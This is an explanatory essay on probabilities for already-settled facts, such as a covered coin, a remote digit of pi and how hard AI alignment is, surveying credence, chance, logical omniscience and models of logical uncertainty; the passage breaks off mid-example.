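# Probabilities for facts that are already settled, such as how hard AI alignment is

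## What does it mean to give a probability to something already settled?

A settled fact is a matter whose answer is already fixed, whether or not anyone knows it. Examples include last night's lottery numbers, even for someone who hasn't looked them up, and whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. People often give probabilities to such facts, although textbooks usually illustrate probability with dice and coins that have yet to land. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about what these probabilities express and which rules they should follow. The disagreement has some practical importance in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers give probabilities for how hard it will be to make advanced systems do what their developers intend, a question whose answer may already be partly fixed.

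### Three questions with the answer one half

Most people would give a probability of one half that a coin about to be tossed will land heads, that a coin already tossed and covered is heads, and that the 10^100th digit of pi is odd.

Just before a coin toss, the set-up (the coin, the hand, the table) is fixed, but the outcome is open, at least on the ordinary view. Nobody knows how the coin will land because that isn't settled yet, and waiting will remove the doubt.

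In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter imagines flipping a coin, peeking at it, covering it and asking someone for "your" probability of heads. He expects most people to hesitate and then, grudgingly, still say "50–50". The outcome is already fixed, so no randomness remains. The probability reflects only the person's ignorance, which Spiegelhalter doesn't share and which a look at the coin would remove.

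The definition of pi has always determined the digit, so a person in doubt about it lacks a calculation rather than an observation. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, remarks that nobody seems to have the computing resources to do the calculation in a reasonable time. Yuan gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, which makes the probability of an odd digit about 1/2. No theorem justifies these probabilities. Mathematicians have not proved that pi is normal in base 10 (roughly, that every string of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence), and a proof would only establish how often digits occur in the long run.

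An online post, *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, compares the digit with a tossed coin in an opaque box and sees no significant difference between them. There may be none for someone who has to bet immediately. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly suggests that the source of uncertainty might not matter whenever a decision is forced. The source matters more when we ask what could change the probability, or whether any probability other than 0 or 1 is allowed.

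### Credence and chance

"Probability" can mean two things in these cases. One is credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. A common definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces to the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, uses betting. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Your credence in the claim is 0.3 if you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 30 cents. The definition has known weaknesses. People may refuse to bet or find a whole range of prices acceptable, and nobody could pay out on a bet about the 10^100th digit of pi. In a later version, your credence is given by the price you regard as fair, whether or not you would make the bet. This version covers all three questions, and it doesn't require the claim to be about the future.

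The other is objective chance, a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone believes. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a tritium atom, which has a certain chance of decaying within a year. Chances change with time. Lewis imagines a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns and 78% at 11:45. She arrives at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. Lewis writes, "What's past is no longer chancy". The covered coin's chance of landing heads was one half until the toss and is now 0 or 1, and for the digit of pi the chance was always 0 or 1. A person who has not looked at the coin can still sensibly have a credence of one half that it landed heads.

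Lewis ties the two together with what he calls the Principal Principle. Write C for a reasonable person's initial credences, X for the claim that the chance of A is x, and E for any other evidence that bears on A only by way of its chance. Then

C(A | X and E) = x.

If you are sure of the chance of an outcome and have no inside information about the outcome, your credence should equal that chance. If you are unsure of the chance, your credence should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how much credence you give each one. For example, someone with 27% credence that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, 22% that it has a 35% chance, and 51% that it has an 80% chance should have 62% credence in heads. None of the three hypotheses puts the chance at 62%, so a stated probability need not be anybody's estimate of a chance.

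People disagree about how much chance the world contains. Lewis thinks that coin-tossing is a genuine chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chance events among molecules. Bloom and Demski hold in *Logical Uncertainty* that when a coin has landed heads, the probability of tails was 0, given the air currents and the muscular movements that went into the throw. Spiegelhalter holds that, outside the subatomic world, probabilities are only rarely estimates of a true quantity in the world. If Bloom and Demski are right, the coin about to be tossed is as settled as the covered one, and anybody who refuses to give probabilities to settled matters must also refuse to give them to coin tosses, the standard example. That seems a good reason not to reject all probabilities for settled matters. It is a weaker reason in the case of the digit of pi, which differs from both coins in another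 way.

### What could have been otherwise

Philosophers describe the difference using possible worlds, which are complete ways the world could have been. *Varieties of Modality* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a claim as necessary if it is true in all possible worlds and contingent if it is true in some but not all. The claim that the covered coin shows heads is contingent, since the coin could have landed tails. If the digit of pi is odd, it is odd in every possible world, at least on the common view that all mathematical truths are necessary. A settled fact can therefore be either contingent or necessary.

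Thinking alone may also fail to reveal a necessary truth. Many philosophers hold that gold could not have had an atomic number other than 79, yet chemists had to discover the number by experiment. There may be no way to learn whether the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is true.

### The rules

The standard rules for probabilities are short. For any claims A and B:

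- P(A) is never less than 0.
- If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. The best-known argument for it uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent who has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. The agent should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will win, so an agent who buys both spends $105, receives $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. The argument applies equally to a coin that is still in the air and one that has landed and is hidden under a hand.

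Conditional probability is the probability of one claim given another:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above 0.

The University of Dundee's teaching page *Example: guessing coin 1* gives a probability to something already settled. One player tosses two fair coins out of sight and truthfully tells a second player that they did not both land tails. The second player then guesses how coin 1 landed. Three equally likely combinations remain, and coin 1 shows heads in two of them, so the probability of heads is (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. Although both coins have already landed, the first player's statement raises the second player's credence in heads and makes a correct guess more likely.

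Bayes' rule follows from the definition. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

Most philosophers who work with credences add a norm for learning, which says that when you learn E and nothing more, your new credence in H should be P(H | E). You drop every possibility that E excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin in his talks to show audiences that their "50–50" rested on trust in him. Suppose a wary listener starts with credence 0.1 that the coin has two heads and otherwise takes it to be fair. Her probability of heads on the first toss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. One head raises her credence in the two-headed coin to 0.1 / 0.55, about 0.18, and five heads in a row raise it to about 0.78. Bayes' rule applies here even though whether the coin has two heads was settled before the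 first toss.

The digit of pi is a harder case. Whether it is odd or even follows from the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi, so a reasoner who is certain of those and obeys the axioms of probability exactly must already be certain of the answer. This requirement is called logical omniscience. Someone who answers "one half" breaks the rules as they stand, even if the answer seems sensible.

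### Two sources of doubt

Writers on statistics and machine learning distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing what is true, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from a process whose outcome varies even when its set-up is known. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the two words to the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for a dice game. A single coin toss can involve both kinds. In an example from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), you have flipped a new coin a handful of times. You are unsure whether it is biased, and a thousand more flips would remove most of that uncertainty. You would still be unsure how the next flip will land, even if those flips showed the coin to be exactly fair.

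The same probability can reflect very different mixtures of chance and ignorance about a settled fact. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, each with probability one half. The probability of heads on the first toss is one half for both coins. After one head, the probability of another is still one half for the fair coin, but it is 1 for the other coin, which must have two heads.

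Many authors in machine learning define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what sort of data one can collect. The paper describes a case in which no amount of data from the conditions where a system will operate removes the uncertainty, but one sample from elsewhere does. The digit of pi is an even clearer problem for the definition, because an impossibly large computer could settle it in an hour without any data. It seems better to define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, and to ask separately what would supply that knowledge.

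The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty sometimes depends on what an analysis includes. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that uncertainty about a coin toss counts as aleatory if the analysis leaves out the physics and as epistemic if it includes the coin's full physical state. *It's all in your head* goes further and treats every probability as a rational degree of belief, whatever the cause of the doubt. On that view, the two terms describe different reasons for being unsure, but the probabilities are of the same kind.

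### Sorting a claim about alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check whether it does. Most current systems are neural networks. Developers train them with a program that repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its outputs score better on some measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the system's answers, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and further training makes the system more likely to give answers that the second model rates highly. Much of the debate about how hard alignment is concerns whether this or any other method is good enough for much more capable systems.

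A claim of the form "method M, applied at scale S, yields systems that behave as intended in conditions C" has no definite answer to be unsure of until someone specifies M, S and C, and how often a system may misbehave and still pass. Once these are specified, the claim has parts of different kinds.

Some of these facts are mathematical. A trained network is the output of a calculation fixed by the program, the data, the arithmetic of the hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes the pseudo-random choices made in training). Its reply to any particular input can be calculated in the same way. Both results are as fixed as a digit of pi, even if nobody ever runs the program. Real training runs vary from one to the next, which complicates the comparison, but each fully specified run has only one possible result.

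Other settled facts are natural ones, which researchers learn by observation and experiment, as one learns how a covered coin landed by lifting the hand. They include what people have already written, which kinds of answer human judges reward, which kinds of error they miss, and which of the many solutions that fit their training data large networks tend to settle on and which they rarely reach. Much of this could have been otherwise. The border with mathematics is not sharp, since how a training program behaves on a given body of data is also a fact about an enormous calculation. In practice, researchers study that behavior by observing it from outside.

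Only the mathematical and natural ingredients are settled. The others are still open: which methods developers will use, what new data they will collect, how carefully they will check the results, and whether they will keep their systems within conditions C. These resemble the coin about to be tossed, except that people can influence them.

A single figure can easily conflate these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has credence 0.3 that M works at S in C, and 0.5 that developers will use M and stay within C. If they do otherwise, she gives a good outcome 0.1. Provided that the developers' choice is no evidence about whether M works, her overall credence in a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. Persuading developers to behave differently would change the 0.5 but not whether M works, and she should revise the 0.3 only if she learns more about M. People who describe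 difficulty scenarios, such as an easy world and a hard one, are mostly trying to describe the settled part separately.

The betting definition partly explains what it means to have a credence of 0.3 that M works. The researcher regards 30 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if M works. Whether her credence can be reasonable is less clear, because part of what she doubts is the output of a calculation, and the axioms of probability appear to allow only 0 or 1 for that. Her credence is also hard to test, because M will turn out either to work or not, and neither result would show that 0.3 was the wrong number. Weather forecasts are easier to test because there are many of them. On the definition Spiegelhalter likes best in his Scientific American essay, which he draws from a wartime paper by Alan Turing, a 70% forecast of rain is grouped with the forecaster's other 70% forecasts,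 and it should rain on about 70% of those occasions. It is much harder to say which other claims should be grouped with a claim about M.

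## Why does probability theory seem to forbid doubt about necessary truths?

Nothing in the standard axioms of probability is about arithmetic, yet they rule out a credence of one half that the 10^100th digit of pi is odd. The derivation is short. For any claim B, "B or not-B" is a logical truth and its two halves cannot both be true, so P(B) + P(not-B) = 1. Since no probability is negative, none can be above 1 either. Now suppose that A entails B, so that A and not-B cannot both be true. Then

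P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B).

The left-hand side is at most 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B). A claim can therefore be no more probable than anything it entails.

Let A be the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi. A reasoner who is certain of A must also be certain of every theorem that follows from it, even if she has never seen a proof. For each digit of pi, one of those theorems gives its value.

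Christensen (2007) points out in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that doubt about a theorem also disturbs credences about ordinary matters. Suppose that T is a truth of logic and that someone has credence 0.1 that T is false and 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow. T cannot be false, so "T is false or it will rain" is logically equivalent to "it will rain" and should also get 0.5. But "T is false" and "it will rain" cannot both be true, so the addition rule gives the same claim 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and her credences about the weather cannot obey the axioms while she doubts T.

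### How much certainty the axioms demand

The reach of this requirement depends on what counts as a logical truth. The table separates four kinds of necessary truth.

| Kind of truth | Example | Do the axioms require certainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("and", "or", "not", "if") | ((p → q) → p) → p, known as Peirce's law | Yes |
| First-order logic (adds "all" and "some") | If there is someone whom everyone loves, then everyone loves someone | Yes, if "logical truth" includes first-order logic |
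| Mathematics | Every natural number is the sum of four squares | Only of someone who is certain of axioms that entail it |
| Other necessities | Gold has atomic number 79 | No |

Humans cannot meet even the weakest demand. Checking Peirce's law takes a truth table with only four rows, but a formula with 100 different letters needs 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can separate all the logical truths of first-order logic from its other sentences.

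In mathematics, probability theory requires only conditional certainty. The usual axioms of arithmetic are not truths of logic, so a person may doubt them, but she must be certain that if they are true, so is any theorem that follows from them. Some arithmetical truths don't follow from those axioms, and she can be unsure of them without violating the rules of probability. Chemists could likewise be unsure of the atomic number of gold before anyone had measured it.

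A stronger requirement comes from treating a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Every necessary truth is true in all possible worlds, so there is only one necessary proposition, and its probability is 1. On this treatment, all four rows of the table get a "yes", and the chemists were unsure of something with the same content as "gold is gold". The mathematics of probability doesn't require this treatment. It assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, and whoever builds the model chooses what counts as an outcome.

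### Using evidence

Logical omniscience is a harmless assumption for coins, since anyone can see that a two-headed coin will land heads every time. The assumption is harder to justify for scientific theories, because Bayes' rule requires P(E | H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and a scientist can't supply it without knowing what the hypothesis implies.

Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in a new theory H and learns of a measurement E, which would have a probability of 0.1 if H were false. If H implies E, her credence in H should rise to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.71. If H implies that E is false, it should fall to 0. Calculating which of these H implies may take months. In the meantime, she might set P(E | H) at 0.5, which would raise her credence in H to about 0.56. The axioms don't allow this compromise, even though it seems reasonable, because P(E |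 H) must be 1 if H implies E and 0 if H implies that E is false. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts it, the standard theory assumes that everything is instantly accessible.

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour drew attention to a related difficulty, now called the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of gravity accounted for the discrepancy, and physicists took this as strong support for it. But if the evidence E is already certain, then P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) equals P(H) for any hypothesis H, so conditioning on a known fact cannot make a hypothesis more probable.

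Part of the trouble is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows everything their beliefs imply. Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implied the shift in Mercury's orbit, and a logically omniscient reasoner could not have learned this. Daniel Garber built a model around this idea. It explains why confidence in the theory rose in 1915, but not why a physicist who has known both the theory and the calculation for years still counts Mercury's orbit as evidence. Solving logical omniscience would therefore solve only part of the problem of old evidence.

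### Selling a ticket that is certain to pay

The main obstacle to dropping this awkward requirement is the betting argument. Someone with credence 0.9 in Peirce's law and 0.1 in its negation has credences that sum to 1, so the pair of bets described earlier would not guarantee her a loss. But she considers 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the law is true, so she is willing to sell one for that amount. The ticket is certain to pay because the law is a logical truth, so she loses 10 cents. Someone who sells a ticket on rain at the same price also loses 10 cents if it rains, but he gains 90 cents if it stays dry, whereas she has no chance of a gain.

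Another argument is based on accuracy instead of money. One common measure of error squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results. Someone who gives 1/10 to each possible value of a digit of pi has an error of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. Someone certain of the right digit has an error of 0. The digit is the same in every possible world, so the certain person has the lower error in all of them.

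Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking replies to the betting argument that only someone who already knows the claim is a tautology can see the sure loss. A bookmaker who also hadn't checked Peirce's law would not know whether to buy the ticket at 90 cents or sell one.

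Both arguments rely on the principle that a choice is irrational if some alternative does better in every possible world. They require logical omniscience only because they leave out worlds that break the laws of logic. Hacking proposes counting all the worlds that the person herself has not yet ruled out. If she has not worked through the truth table, these include some in which Peirce's law is false and she keeps her 90 cents.

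She will lose the money whether or not she sees it coming, as a defender of the argument may point out, but this doesn't show that she is irrational. Someone who bets on a horse without knowing that it has already lost the race will also lose his money, and nobody thinks this makes him irrational. The betting argument needs to show that doubting a tautology is irrational, but it seems to show only that it can be expensive.

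### An ideal that nobody meets

Many defenders of the standard theory accept that no person could be certain of every theorem, but say the axioms describe an ideal rather than a duty. Christensen compares obeying the axioms to efficiency in cars. No car can be perfectly efficient, but the closer it comes, the better, other things being equal. He also argues that we can call people irrational even if they couldn't do better, since we call a person with paranoid schizophrenia irrational without assuming that he could.

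Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, holds that rationality requires logical omniscience. In his view, logical facts themselves justify certainty in logical truths, whether or not anyone has worked them out. He thinks people apply a lower standard when they judge rationality in everyday life, one that allows for human limits.

This defence works well for a student who is halfway through her first truth table. She falls short of the ideal, but nobody should blame her, and each row brings her closer. The defence works less well for the digit of pi. The ideal credences are 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine, but a person who can't do the calculation doesn't know which digit should get the 1. Becoming certain of a digit picked at random would give her about a one in ten chance of matching the ideal, yet giving 1/10 to each digit is plainly more sensible.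 Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, doubts that knowing remote digits is a matter of rationality at all, rather than of speed, memory or being well informed.

Christensen raises a more serious difficulty for his own defence. He imagines that he has proved a somewhat complex theorem of logic, T, and has checked the proof several times. He still wouldn't bet his house against a nickel that it is correct, because he has made mistakes before. Then a trusted colleague tells him that a friend has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people who take it prone to reasoning errors, and most of them notice only unusually sweaty palms. He has just had coffee with this friend, and his palms are sweaty.

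He should now be much less confident in T, even if he is in the immune 1% and the proof is sound. He could be certain of T, as the axioms require, but that would make him less rational. Christensen concludes that our ideals conflict, because someone in this position can't respect both logic and the evidence about his own reliability.

Schwarz replies that an ideal agent would not base beliefs about logic on reasoning. Smithies holds that logic supplies the justification and that experience can only help or hinder a person in using it, so he can say that the news about the coffee leaves the justification for T unchanged. Both may be right about a being that never makes mistakes, but neither reply helps the man with sweaty palms decide how confident to be. A review of Christensen's book *Putting Logic in its Place* agrees with him that a theory of rationality need not offer useful advice, but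 finds serious difficulties in treating obedience to the axioms as an ideal for human beings. Someone who has to bet on a theorem does need advice, and can get very little from the ideal.

### Doubt about what a sentence says

Robert Stalnaker defends the standard theory by reinterpreting the doubt. He treats propositions as sets of possible worlds, so there is only one necessary proposition, and he holds that nobody doubts it. A person who seems to doubt a theorem is instead unsure whether a certain sentence expresses that proposition. That is a contingent matter, because words could have had other meanings, so a credence of one half doesn't violate the rules of probability.

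Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* discusses O'Leary, who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both are names for Venus). For all O'Leary knows, people use "Hesperus" for a heavenly body that appears in the evening where Venus does, and "Phosphorus" for a different one that appears in the morning. In such a world, the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be false, so an astronomer who tells O'Leary that it is true gives him a reason to rule that world out. The same account works for someone who reads that 11 + 1 = 100 and doesn't realise that the numbers are in base two.

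Stalnaker's explanation is much less convincing for the digit of pi. People who are unsure whether the digit is odd know what "pi", "digit" and "odd" mean. Stalnaker could answer that they have not worked out what the whole sentence means. But the meanings of the words and the rules for combining them entail whether the sentence expresses a necessary truth, and a reasoner who obeys the axioms is certain of whatever follows from what she is certain of. She would therefore have to know whether the sentence is true, so the view still requires logical omniscience, now about language. The view also has trouble explaining doubts that people share. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, a French mathematician and a Japanese one could have the same doubt about it without knowing each other's languages.

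### Learning a logical fact

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew keeps the betting and accuracy arguments and follows Hacking on which worlds count as possible. He then works out what the arguments require of someone who doesn't know all of logic, and how her credences should change as she learns more.

His example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Someone who hasn't noticed this relationship has eight combinations of true and false to consider, and she can assign any credences to the three sentences without exposing herself to a sure loss. She may even be less confident in C than in A. Once she sees that C is "A or B", she can rule out four combinations. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If she also learns that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal that sum.

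Pettigrew also shows how to revise particular credences. Suppose a person knows that C is the claim "A or B", and has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. These credences give a weight of 2/12 to A and B both being true, 1/12 to A alone, 6/12 to B alone and 3/12 to neither. When she learns that A and B are not both true, she deletes the first weight and scales up the others until they sum to 1. Her credences become 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C. She would treat ordinary evidence the same way, although what she learned here may be a point of pure logic. If she plans to revise in any other way, someone else can set up a series of bets on which she loses in every world that is possible for her.

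Pettigrew uses a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good to explain why this does not excuse people who never bother to think. By the theorem, a person's expected payoff, judged by her present credences, is never lower if she waits for free information than if she decides at once. If the information has a cost, she should get it whenever the expected gain is greater. Suppose there is a one-dollar prize for naming a remote digit of pi. A guess is worth 10 cents on average and a correct calculation is worth a dollar, so she should do the calculation if it costs less than 90 cents and otherwise guess. A logic teacher who is unsure of an elementary law is open to criticism because he could check it in a moment, but a beginner may not deserve the same criticism. A being that could think without effort ought to know all of logic, though it might still need effort to make observations. Pettigrew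 can thus explain why logical omniscience seemed a plausible ideal without requiring it of anybody else.

Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how reasoning rules out a world. On one natural reading, someone who has read the rules and clues of a sudoku has ruled out every grid that breaks any of them. Only one grid is left, so she would have to be certain of the solution before working it out. Pettigrew can say that she rules out a grid only when her own thinking has excluded it. That seems right, but then his rules constrain her credences only after she has done the difficult part of the reasoning.

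## Which models let a reasoner be unsure of a necessary truth?

Suppose claim A entails claim B, but a physicist hasn't noticed. A might be her new theory, and B a claim about the result of an experiment nobody has run yet. As far as she can tell, there are four possibilities.

| Case | Credence before she notices | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| A without B (impossible) | 0.1 | 0 |
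| B without A | 0.2 | 2/9 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 4/9 |

At first her credence in A is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and her credence in B is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Her mistake is giving 0.1 to A being true without B. These two totals don't show it, because A is less probable than B, as the axioms require. When she notices the entailment, she sets that case to 0 and scales up the others until they sum to 1, as Pettigrew recommends. Her credence in A falls from 0.40 to 0.33, and in B it rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

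It is hard to say what the 0.1 was a credence in. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, "A without B" is the empty set, as is any contradiction, so its probability has to be 0. "A" and "A and B" are also true in exactly the same possible worlds, yet her credences in them were 0.4 and 0.3. A model of her doubt must therefore be hyperintensional, meaning that it can distinguish between claims that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats it as a form of logical omniscience to assume that people know whatever is logically equivalent to what they know. It describes the task as balancing idealisation against people's actual logical abilities.

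### Entailments as separate claims

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber says he thinks failing to know the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He blames the demand for certainty about necessary truths on the wish to build a scientific robot that has a credence for every sentence in one complete language of science. He would rather treat probability theory as a hand-held calculator, where a scientist enters only the claims relevant to the problem and treats each as a unit without internal structure.

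The physicist would enter A, B and the further claim "A entails B". The possible states of the world are then all the combinations of true and false for these three claims, including some in which "A entails B" is false. She can give that claim any credence she likes without accepting bets that lose in every state. Garber adds one constraint, so that "entails" means something like what it should:

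P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

The reasoner gives no credence to a state in which A is true and entails B but B is false. Garber proves that she can obey this constraint and still be unsure of every entailment, except that she must reject any supposed entailment from a tautology to a contradiction. When she learns that A entails B, she conditions on it as she would on the result of an experiment.

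Garber built the model for cases such as Mercury's orbit, in which B is already certain. In his numerical example, a person has credence 0.3 that A is true and entails B, 0.1 that A is true and doesn't entail B, 0.1 that A is false and entails B, and 0.5 that A is false and doesn't entail B. Her credence in A is 0.4. When she learns that A entails B, her credence in A rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

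Striking out the impossible case can't produce this rise. It removes a case in which A is true and none in which A is false, so it can only make A less probable. If B is already certain, the impossible case has zero probability and removing it changes nothing. Garber's model can produce a rise because it lets a person think that a true theory is more likely than a false one to entail the known facts. The two methods agree if the physicist thinks the entailment is equally likely in each of the three cases compatible with it. Garber shows only that a coherent person could have credences like those in his example. He leaves open whether Einstein had them in 1915.

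The calculator's user must still be certain of every tautology she can build from her basic claims with "and", "or" and "not", and the philosopher Ellery Eells objected that some of these will always be too complicated for her. Oddly, she must be certain of Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, but may doubt that "(p → q) → p" entails "p", because she entered the claim about entailment as a unit. Garber sees no contradiction here, since being certain that a sentence is true differs from being certain that it is logically valid. Skipper and Bjerring's more basic objection, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, is that people mostly miss entailments because they have limited mental resources for reasoning, and restricting their vocabulary doesn't represent that.

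### Worlds that break the laws of logic

In 1975 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. An impossible world is a described situation that breaks some law of logic or mathematics, though a reasoner may not notice. Hintikka's proposal was about belief, but Skipper and Bjerring show how to extend it to credences. Your credence in a claim is then the total weight of all the worlds, possible or impossible, in which it is true.

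The physicist's 0.1 is then the weight of the impossible worlds in which A is true and B is false. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic can likewise doubt Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Even if the conjecture follows from the axioms, there are impossible worlds in which the axioms are true and the conjecture isn't.

It matters a great deal which impossible worlds we allow, because if we allow all of them, no rule of reasoning constrains a person's credences. An impossible world can then be any inconsistent or incomplete list of sentences, including one that contains "it is sunny and windy" but not "it is sunny". Someone could have credence 0.8 that it is sunny and windy and only 0.3 that it is sunny, and we would have no grounds within the model for criticising her.

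We could instead require the worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, in which "P or not-P" is not a general law. But the reasoner would then have to know every theorem of the weaker logic, and people miss the difficult ones too.

A more natural compromise is to allow only worlds where obvious entailments hold, but this brings back logical omniscience. Suppose B follows from A by a long proof, each step of which is obvious, and consider a world where A is true and B isn't. Some step in the proof must have premises that are true in that world and a conclusion that isn't. Since that step is obvious, the compromise excludes the world. The same reasoning excludes every world that violates an entailment with a proof of this kind.

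Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a version for credences. If each claim in a series obviously entails the next, and a person's credence never falls across an obvious entailment, then

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ).

Her credence in the last claim must therefore be at least as high as her credence in the first, however hard the connection is to see. Defining "obvious" more carefully doesn't help, because any definition that covers the usual simple rules of inference allows long chains of them.

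### Counting steps

Skipper and Bjerring allow every impossible world and represent a person's logical ability by how her credences can change. She can perform at most n steps of inference, using a fixed set of simple rules. One sentence n-entails another if she can get from the first to the second in at most n steps. For example, if n is 1, she can infer "A and B" from "(A and B) and C", and "A" from "A and B". She can't infer "A" from "(A and B) and C", because that takes two steps, so being able to make each inference in a chain no longer means she can make the whole chain.

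When the reasoner makes inferences, she replaces each impossible world with one of equal weight that contains everything in the original and perhaps some consequences she can derive from it in n steps. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if A n-entails B and her credence in A is x, there is some n-step line of reasoning after which her credence in B is at least x. She can also become certain of any tautology provable in n steps or fewer. She can infer nothing if n is 0, but could work out all of logic if n had no limit and her set of rules were complete.

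This model gives the physicist different figures. If B is within her reach, she adds it to the impossible worlds in which A is true. Her credence in B rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and her credence in A stays at 0.4. But those worlds still contain "not B", so her credences in B and "not B" now sum to 1.1. Reasoning in this model can add sentences to a world but can't remove them, so it never lowers her credence in anything. To reach 0.33 and 0.56, she would need another rule for discarding a world once she found a contradiction in it.

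Skipper and Bjerring acknowledge other drawbacks. The usual definition of conditional probability uses P(A and B), which no longer works because an impossible world can contain both A and B but not the sentence "A and B". They instead use the weight of the worlds that contain A and B as separate sentences, and Bayes' rule still holds. More generally, though, the truth of a compound sentence in an impossible world no longer depends on the truth of its parts.

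Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what people can infer, not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every inference within reach, since that would only fill the mind with trivialities. This is true of most inferences, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who is deciding whether to take sunglasses and leaves her credence at 0.8 for "sunny and windy" and 0.3 for "sunny". In the model, making no inferences is always allowed, so she breaks no rule.

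### Separate stores of information

In the early 1980s, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested that one person may have several separate stores of information that guide different activities, an idea known as fragmentation. Elga and Rayo illustrate it with a crossword solver who has the last two letters of a six-letter word, M and T, but can't complete it. She knows that "dreamt" is an English word and would say so if asked. She can use this information when she is writing an essay, but not when she is looking at the blank squares.

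Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table. Each row describes a type of situation and gives a separate set of credences that obey the probability axioms. She should choose the option with the highest expected value under the row for her present situation. If she is logically competent, she must respect each obvious entailment in the rows where she is attending to the claims involved. But she may have P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) in one row and P(A₂) ≤ P(A₃) in another, and neither row then has to have P(A₁) ≤ P(A₃), so the chaining argument no longer works.

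The rows contain only possible worlds, so Elga and Rayo rely on Stalnaker's idea that a person can be unsure whether a sentence expresses a necessary truth. On its own, that idea seemed to require omniscience about language. Fragmentation removes the requirement because a person may know what all the words mean and how they combine without having all this information in one row. Elga and Rayo give the example of the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood the system he had invented but didn't see that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him. Frege found the relevant consequence of his axioms obvious only when he attended to it.

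The model also covers the process of thinking. Elga and Rayo imagine that Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

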